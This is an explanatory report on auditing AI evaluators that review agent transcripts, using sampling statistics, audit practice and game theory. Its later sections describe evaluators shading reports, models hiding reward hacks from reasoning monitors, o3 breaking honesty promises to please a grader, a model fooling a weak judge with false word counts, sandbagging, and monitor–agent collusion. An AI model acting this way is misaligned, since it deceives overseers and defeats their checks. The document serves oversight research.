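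A finer version, *risk-weighted sampling*, gives each transcript its own probability of selection, based on a risk score. Each miss then counts as one divided by that probability. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which applies this method to online content, also reports the *effective sample size*:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

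For the 500 checks above, this is about 307. Uneven weights can reduce precision, but the loss may be worthwhile if the risk scores are good. It is worthwhile here because most of the misses are in the risky group.

The risk score can come from another AI model, as long as every report has some minimum chance of selection. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves this for a method of testing whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. A poor or even hostile model can waste checks on the wrong cases, but it can't invalidate the result. The method also saves work by checking only cases where the two versions disagree. If the company replaced its evaluator and the old and new versions disagreed on 300 of the 10,000 runs, reading those 300 would show which version made fewer errors, but it wouldn't reveal any misses they shared.

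### Planted cases

To measure an evaluator's sensitivity, a company needs to test it on runs that contain misconduct. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations, but found it difficult to collect that many even when they focused on flagged transcripts. At a misconduct rate of 1%, a company would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 violations. The company can avoid this search by planting known misconduct.

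If the evaluator catches a share *s* of *m* planted cases, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *m*]

An evaluator that catches 80 of 100 planted cases has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. If it has also flagged 80 real cases, the company can estimate how many it missed:

real cases missed = real cases caught × (1 − *s*) / *s* = 80 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 20

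This works only if planted misconduct is as hard to detect as real misconduct. If the evaluator caught 95% of the planted cases because they were too obvious, the company would estimate about 4 misses instead of 20. Mohl and colleagues found realistic cases hard to make. When they gave agents the answers to a task, the agents often solved it honestly, so the transcripts contained little evidence of the flaw. When they told the agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners nearly always detected the flaw, but these cases were much less realistic. The researchers used artificial cases only to develop the scanners and measured performance on real ones.

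With a known sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the company could also estimate the rate of misconduct without reading the flags. If the evaluator flags a share *q* of runs, the estimate is:

rate of misconduct = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the running example, this is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%, which is correct. But if the company believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.36%. As *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* explains, false alarms matter most when violations are rare. Measuring *f* precisely enough to estimate the rate of misconduct to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 30,000 transcripts that someone had confirmed were harmless, so reading the 278 flags is much easier.

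### Deciding beforehand how many errors to accept

A plan that allows no errors often rejects a good evaluator. In the running example, 398 checks without a miss would show that the miss rate was below 0.75%. The evaluator's true miss rate is only 0.21%, but it would still have a 56% chance of missing at least once in 398 checks and so failing.

Auditors solve this problem with *attribute sampling*, in which they choose the sample size and the acceptable number of errors together. If they will accept up to *c* errors, they choose a sample large enough that, if the true error rate equaled the tolerable rate, they would find *c* or fewer errors at most 5% or 10% of the time. GAO's table for a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence allows no errors in 45 items, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158.

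The company could do the same for its tolerable miss rate of 0.75%, at 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Checks needed | Chance that the company's evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 398 | 44% |
| 1 | about 630 | 63% |
| 2 | about 840 | 75% |

Extra checks make the test fairer to a good evaluator without making it easier for a bad one.

The company must choose the plan before it sees the results. GAO tells auditors that expanding a sample after finding errors is generally inappropriate unless they planned for it. For example, an auditor might check 45 items, find one error, and then check 33 more to try to meet the limit of one error in 78 items. With a true error rate of 5%, the chance of passing at either stage would be about 14% instead of 10%.

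Missing evidence should normally count against the evaluator. If an auditor can't examine a selected item or test it in another suitable way, GAO and the PCAOB generally treat the item as an error. A company that can't find 3 of its 398 selected transcripts should therefore count them as misses.

The company shouldn't copy the auditors' tolerable error rates. The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of an error rate above 5% is acceptably low. That standard applies to breaches of controls, such as a missing approval on an invoice, many of which cause no loss. In the company's case, every run the evaluator misses involves serious misconduct. An evaluator that called every run clean would pass a random check of 60 reports 55% of the time.

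### Election audits and close results

Some American election officials use *risk-limiting audits*, in which people check more and more ballots by hand until they have strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is right or have counted every ballot. *Auditing Elections* defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

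The sample size depends on how close the result is. In one type of audit, people compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of them. An error on one ballot can change the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, when the machine gives a vote for one to the other. So if the winner's reported margin is a share *m* of the ballots and the outcome is wrong, at least *m*/2 of the ballots must have errors. If the auditors find no errors, a simple version of the calculation is the earlier formula with *m*/2 as the error rate:

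*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*/2), or about 6/*m*

A margin of 20% requires checking 29 ballots, 2% requires 299 and 0.2% requires 2,995. Real audits use somewhat different formulas because they must also allow for discrepancies. The online calculator *rlacalc* takes the margin, the risk limit and the number of discrepancies in each direction as inputs.

How much people have to check also depends on whether they check single items or whole batches. Stark (2023) estimated that, if the reported results were accurate, confirming a presidential result in California would take about 70 ballots with a method based on individual ballots and about 26,700 ballots with one that compares whole batches.

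The company's equivalent of a margin is the gap between the evaluator's miss rate and the tolerable rate of 0.75%. At a miss rate of 0.21%, the evaluator has a better-than-even chance of passing with about 630 checks. If its miss rate were 0.5%, it would need about 2,900 checks in a large set of reports for an even chance.

Election officials also decide beforehand what happens if the sample doesn't confirm the result. The company could commit in advance to reading all the "clean" transcripts, or to suspending the agent, if its checks fail to show that the miss rate is tolerable. The ballots and transcripts themselves must be trustworthy, since even a full hand count of altered ballots could confirm the wrong winner.

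### Combining many cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones

So far, the evaluator's verdicts have helped only to choose which transcripts to read. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses them to estimate the overall rate of misconduct. A trusted reader checks a random sample of all the runs, and the difference between the reader's findings and the evaluator's verdicts is used to correct the evaluator's overall flag rate:

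estimate = evaluator's flag rate on all runs + average of (truth − verdict) in the checked sample

A bad run or a flag counts as 1, and a harmless run or a "clean" verdict counts as 0. In the running example, the evaluator flags 2.78% of runs. Suppose someone reads 500 random transcripts and finds five bad runs, while the evaluator flagged 14 of the 500. The correction is (5 − 14)/500, or −1.8 percentage points, so the estimated rate of bad runs is 2.78% − 1.8% = 0.98%.

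This estimate is right on average, however biased the evaluator is, but it may not be precise. With *N* unchecked runs and *n* checked ones, its variance is:

variance of verdicts / *N* + variance of (truth − verdict) / *n*

When *N* is large, almost all the variance comes from the second term, which is about 0.0215/*n* in the running example. Ignoring the evaluator and just counting the bad runs in the sample gives an estimate with a variance of 0.0099/*n*, less than half as much. The corrected estimate is less precise because the evaluator raises so many false alarms.

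The remedy is to average the corrected estimate with the simple count. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for each. With a very large number of free verdicts, the best combination makes each trusted check worth:

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the running example, *ρ* is 0.47, so each check is worth about 1.3. Reading 500 transcripts with the evaluator's help is as informative as reading about 640 without it.

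### The factor-of-two limit

The limit that Kohli cites follows from this formula. Dorner and colleagues proved that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, a trusted check combined with any number of the judge's verdicts is worth at most two trusted checks without them.

Under the theorem's assumptions, *ρ*² can't exceed one half. The truth and the verdict must both be yes-or-no answers, and checkers must choose cases at random. The estimation method must be right on average and can use only the verdicts and the checks. The judge must agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.

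The running example shows why the limit is close to two. The agent behaves badly in 100 of 10,000 runs. If an evaluator also makes 100 errors, in the best case it catches all 100 bad runs and raises 100 false alarms. Half its flags are then wrong, and each trusted check is worth 1.98 checks made without the evaluator. If its errors are instead all missed bad runs, it flags nothing and its verdicts are worthless.

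When misconduct is rare, even a very capable evaluator can be subject to the limit. The company's evaluator agrees with the truth 97.8% of the time, but the agent behaves well 99% of the time. The limit depends on which of them makes fewer errors, not on which is more intelligent. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the evaluator makes only *ε* times as many errors as the agent, the limit rises to 2/*ε*. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about 20 errors for every 100 the agent makes, so the limit would be about 10, though each check would actually be worth about five.

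The experiments used models that are now out of date, and the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On a large multiple-choice test, each trusted answer was worth less than two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting judges express uncertainty instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but it did not raise that value above two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

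The limit applies to random checks, so an overseer may be able to do better by choosing which cases to check. If the company read all 278 flagged transcripts and 500 random "clean" ones, its estimate of the misconduct rate would have a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for 778 transcripts chosen at random from all the runs. Random reading would take about 2,550 transcripts, more than three times as many, to be equally precise. But when Dorner and colleagues tested adding prediction-powered inference to a sample that was already stratified, using leading models, it rarely more than doubled the value of each check.

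Most later work tries to choose the checks better or make better use of what the overseer knows about the judge. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has the AI judge rate every item and people rate only some, with people rating more of the types of items for which the AI's ratings are poor predictors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate into the estimate. The theorem doesn't apply if the overseer has reliable information about those rates from elsewhere, such as planted cases, because it assumes no such information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that prediction-powered inference doesn't need either rate and is right on average even in small samples.

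Random checks also protect against errors that several evaluators share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that keeps its stated confidence level even if the overseer looks at the results repeatedly and stops early. In one simulation, the correlation between the evaluators' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in another, all the evaluators failed on the same 8% of cases. The confidence level still held because it depends on the randomly chosen human checks. Inaccurate evaluators make the estimate less precise but don't affect its confidence level.

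### Sample sizes

The table assumes that the checks are a random sample from a large set of "clean" reports and that the reader recognises every miss. If the reader catches only a share *s* of misses, the required number of checks is the table's figure divided by *s*. The last column allows one miss, so a good evaluator is less likely to fail by bad luck.

| Tolerable miss rate | 90% confidence, no misses | 95% confidence, no misses | 99% confidence, no misses | 95% confidence, one miss allowed |
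|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 | 236 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 | 947 |
| 0.2% | 1,151 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 2,371 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

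## Spot checks when the summariser may shade its report

The sample sizes above apply when the evaluator's mistakes are accidental. But an evaluator may also *shade* its report, making the agent look better than the evidence warrants by leaving things out or choosing milder words. A human contractor might do this to keep a client, and a model might do it if its training rewarded reports that people liked to read. Spot checks can remove the incentive to shade as well as measure the error rate, but the number of checks needed to remove the incentive depends on different quantities from those used above.

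### When silence gives the bad news away

A reader can sometimes learn from a biased reporter. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold information about his product, and found that buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

Suppose each transcript contains between 0 and 4 breaches of the company's rules, with each number equally likely, and the evaluator chooses its report to make the overseer's estimate as low as possible. The evaluator can prove the number by pointing to the record, or leave the number out, but it can't make a false claim. If it never gave a number, the overseer would assume the average, which is 2. An evaluator that found 0 or 1 would therefore do better to report it. The overseer would then take a missing number to mean 2, 3 or 4 breaches, with an average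 of 3, so the evaluator would do better to report 2 as well. That leaves 3 and 4, with an average of 3.5, so the evaluator also reports 3. A missing number now means 4, so the overseer always learns the number. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The argument depends on the overseer being able to verify the claims, knowing that the evaluator has the information, and knowing which way the evaluator is biased. Ronald Dye (1985), an accounting researcher, showed that when a manager may have no news to report, some bad news stays hidden, because investors can't distinguish a manager who has no news from one who is hiding bad news.

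In the example, suppose the evaluator fails to work out the number of breaches in 20% of transcripts and can't prove that it failed. It then reports 0, 1 or 2 breaches but withholds 3 or 4. When the evaluator gives no number, the overseer's best estimate is about 2.9, so an evaluator that found 3 gains slightly by hiding it. The evaluator gives no number for about 52% of transcripts, and in roughly three-fifths of those it has found the number and is withholding it. If it failed on only 5% of transcripts, it could hide only the worst result, 4.

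Dye's case is the normal one for a weaker evaluator, because everyone expects it to miss things. When a report doesn't mention the email to an outside address, the evaluator may have hidden it, misread it or never reached that part of the transcript. The less capable the evaluator is, the more believable it is that the omission was an honest mistake.

The company can take away some of these excuses. If its software logs what the evaluator opened, the evaluator can't plausibly claim that it never received the email. If the report form requires an entry such as "messages to outside addresses: none", leaving out the email means making a false statement that someone can check. The company can also compare the evaluator's miss rates on planted cases. If the evaluator misses 20% of outside emails sent by its own developer's agent, but only 5% of equally obvious ones sent by other developers' agents,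 lack of skill doesn't explain the difference.

### What an unverifiable score can convey

A suspicion score of 2 out of 10 is harder to test than a claim about an email. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if nobody can verify it and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

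In their standard example, adapted here, the severity of an agent's conduct is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The evaluator knows the severity and wants the overseer's estimate to be 10 points too low. If the overseer believed exact numbers, the evaluator would report 10 less than the true severity. The overseer would then add 10 back, so the evaluator would subtract more, and the overseer could no longer infer the severity from exact numbers.

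The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, in effect "below 70" and "above 70". The overseer responds with estimates of 35 and 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a severity of exactly 70, the evaluator would like an estimate of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to move the boundary. With a bias of 2 points, a stable arrangement could have as many as five messages. With a bias of 25 points or more, the reports would carry no information about severity.

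An overseer who suspects bias should therefore ask for recipients, amounts and quotations more than for scores. Spot checks can also give a verdict consequences for the evaluator, which might then be penalised for a misleading one.

### How often to check

Let *g* be what the evaluator gains by shading a report if nobody notices, and *L* what it loses if it is caught. The overseer checks a share *q* of reports, and a check detects shading with probability *d*. The probability of being caught is then *qd*, and the expected value of shading is:

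(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL*

This is negative, so that honesty pays better, when:

*qd* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the summariser gains 1 from undetected shading and loses 9 when caught, the probability of being caught must exceed 10% to make shading unprofitable. If checks detect shading 80% of the time, the overseer must check more than 12.5% of reports (10% / 0.8). The dishonest chart in the court example was unprofitable above a 10% chance of discovery for the same reason.

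Checking 12.5% of the 9,722 "clean" reports would take about 1,215 checks and cost about $182,000. Unlike the sample needed to estimate an error rate, this number grows in proportion to the number of reports, because an evaluator's incentive to shade a report depends on the chance that someone will check that report. A million reports would need 125,000 checks.

A heavier penalty reduces the number of checks needed. If one proven case of shading led the company to discard all the evaluator's reports and replace the evaluator, *L* might be 180 instead of 9. The required checking rate would fall to about 0.7%, or roughly 70 reports. But the checker may be unable to tell shading from an honest mistake. Those 70 checks would have about an 11% chance of wrongly condemning an honest evaluator with 20 accidental misses among its "clean" reports.

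Checking more reports can't make up for very poor checks. Since *q* can't exceed 100%, *d* itself must be greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, that threshold is 10%, so even checking every report wouldn't deter a kind of omission that checkers notice only 8% of the time.

The gain from shading may also vary between reports. If hiding an unauthorised payment is worth 3 and the loss is still 9, the company must check more than 31% of the reports on runs with payments. A single rate based on the average gain would be too low to deter shading in the reports where the gain is largest.

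### Why checks must be unpredictable

The formula assumes that the evaluator can't tell which reports the company will check. If the company checked every eighth report, the evaluator could be honest in those and shade the rest. External auditors avoid this problem by not letting internal auditors help choose unannounced tests. The company can avoid it by choosing which reports to check at random, after the evaluator has finished them. It can still announce the overall rate of checks, because checks deter shading only if the evaluator expects them.

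Game theorists call this kind of conflict an *inspection game*. The overseer would save money by not checking an evaluator that never shaded its reports, but an evaluator that was never checked would shade them. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. The overseer checks a random 12.5% of reports, which makes shading and honesty equally profitable for the evaluator, and the evaluator shades just often enough to make checking worth its cost.

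In the running example, a check costs $150. If a shaded report conceals misconduct that would cost $20,000, and a check has an 80% chance of finding it, checking a shaded report saves $16,000 on average. Checking therefore breaks even when 150 / 16,000, or about 0.94%, of reports are shaded. A larger penalty would reduce the number of checks but not this percentage, which depends only on the overseer's costs and the quality of the checks. The overseer can do better by committing in advance to checking slightly more than 12.5% of reports and keeping to that rate even when the checks find nothing. If the head of safety cuts the budget after a clean year, the summariser will again have a reason to shade its reports.

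### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

Checks by a skilled person are expensive, so a company might prefer to reward two evaluators when they agree. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this choice for large classes in which students grade each other's essays. *Peer prediction* methods reward a grader according to how their report compares with other graders' reports. Under some of these methods, when all students grade carefully and honestly, no student gains by being the only one to change.

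But other arrangements are stable too. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If all the students grade by those, they will agree with each other without reading the essay. Gao and colleagues proved that no general method based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest grading always earns every grader the highest reward, because the method can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

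They then allowed teaching assistants to grade some essays. One option is to reward students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and with other students on the rest. A simpler option is to reward agreement with the assistant on those essays and give a fixed reward for the rest. The simpler option needed fewer assistants' grades than any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of. It also gave a stronger guarantee, since careful grading is then best for each student whatever the others do.

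An invented example shows why. Essays are either good or bad, agreement earns 10 points, and careful reading costs a student effort worth 1 point. Careful students agree with the assistant 90% of the time, and students who go by length agree 50% of the time. With a fixed payment for unchecked essays, careful reading pays if the assistant checks more than 25% of them:

check rate × 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) > 1

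Now suppose unchecked students earn the 10 points by agreeing with each other. Two careful students, whose mistakes are independent, agree 82% of the time, but two who go by length always agree. For everyone to do better by reading carefully than by going by length, the assistant must now check about 48% of essays, because the checks have to outweigh both the reward for easy agreement and the effort of reading.

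Two models that read transcripts could settle on a similar shortcut, such as accepting the agent's own confident explanation. A company that trains or selects evaluators by how often they agree would then reward the shortcut. Gao and colleagues had used the simpler system in a large class over three years and found that it worked well. But their theory is about people who dislike effort and understand how they will be rewarded, which may not describe a language model.

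### When the penalty is a training signal

A person who learns that the company checks one report in eight can decide to be more careful. A finished model doesn't change when the company catches it shading a report, unless the company retrains it or tells it about the checks and it responds to the warning. Spot checks on a model that the company neither retrains nor warns may therefore measure shading without deterring it.

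In training, rewards and penalties change the model directly. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing its task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. The same deterrence condition applies here, because training can favour violations if they still earn more on average than compliance after the penalties. Baum adds that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

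That means *d* may not stay fixed. The penalty could discourage shading at first, then select for the kinds of shading that checkers don't notice. If training lowered the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the company in the example would have to check 25% of reports instead of 12.5%. If the rate fell below 10%, even checking every report would not be enough.

Google reported a training run in which a penalty changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with *reward hacking*, or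 earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

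If the company penalises its evaluator, it should base the penalty on a comparison between the report and the transcript. Penalising reasoning such as "I could leave out this email" might only remove that sentence from the reasoning, and the evaluator could still leave out the email. The company should also keep some spot checks out of training, because good results on checks similar to those used in training may show only that the model has learned what the checkers look for.

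### Models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks will earn reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, then further trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

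Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far less honest when it didn't. An overseer who tested it only under a grader known to value honesty would have concluded that training had improved it. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers on matters of style, while their responses to other conflicts changed comparatively little.

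A model like this might be easy to deter when it expects a check, but it has less reason to report honestly when it doesn't. It might also adapt to the checker's preferences, so a reviewer who gives higher marks to short, reassuring reports would get more of them.

These versions of o3 are old and had no safety training, so the figures don't describe current products. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the underlying pressure may remain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

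### Paying for admissions separately

OpenAI has tried to make honesty easier rather than penalise dishonesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first does its task and earns the usual reward. It then writes a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the task.

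In the deterrence formula, this brings *g* close to zero because the model gains almost nothing by hiding its misconduct. Even a small chance of being caught should then be enough to deter it. Barak and colleagues also argue that an admission is easier to verify than a claim of success, since the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting, to grade text that had to have a set number of words in each sentence. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing broken rules in the answers. Yet the model's confessions about whether it had broken the rules, which the same judge graded, became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all the failures. This is encouraging for an overseer with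 a weaker evaluator, because the judge could confirm faults it couldn't find by itself once the model had admitted them.

Later tests used kinds of misconduct that differed from the training tasks. After training, the model was more likely to say plainly that its bad behaviour had broken a rule, instead of expressing uncertainty. Results varied and appeared to get worse in a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model mostly admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Confessions also failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose, so they are least useful for faults the model hasn't noticed. Some of the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

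Easy verification also helps only up to a point. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle act of sabotage 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a truthful explanation of it 5% of the time. If both outcomes reduce the model's reward equally, it would earn more on average by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the sabotage. Confessions may therefore work best for misconduct that is easy to explain.

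An earlier method trains the model on conversations in which it gives a wrong answer and then admits it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that this made models more likely to reveal hidden goals under questioning, even with instructions to conceal them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) found a serious side effect. Their version of the method also taught GPT-4.1 to make errors, and it then gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained on the model's own mistakes instead, the rate was 11%, but the honesty no longer carried over well to other situations. They concluded that the original method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

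*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes avoiding this conflict by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights. These weights stay off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't damage that work.

### When the evaluator and the agent have something in common

So far we have assumed that the evaluator's gains and losses are separate from the agent's, but the two may share them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one leading AI agent is typically used to monitor another. Such agents may be copies of one model or have learned from similar data and graders.

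If a developer trains the evaluator and the agent together and rewards both when a run ends with a clean report, both benefit when the evaluator shades its report. They need only respond to the same cue, without communicating or intending to cooperate. Shared training can also give them the same blind spots, which look much like collusion to an overseer who sees only clean reports.

Spot checks can expose either problem if the checker is independent of both models. The company can also make shading less likely by keeping the evaluator's reward separate from the agent's success, and by withholding the agent's comments about its own conduct until the evaluator has recorded what the agent did.
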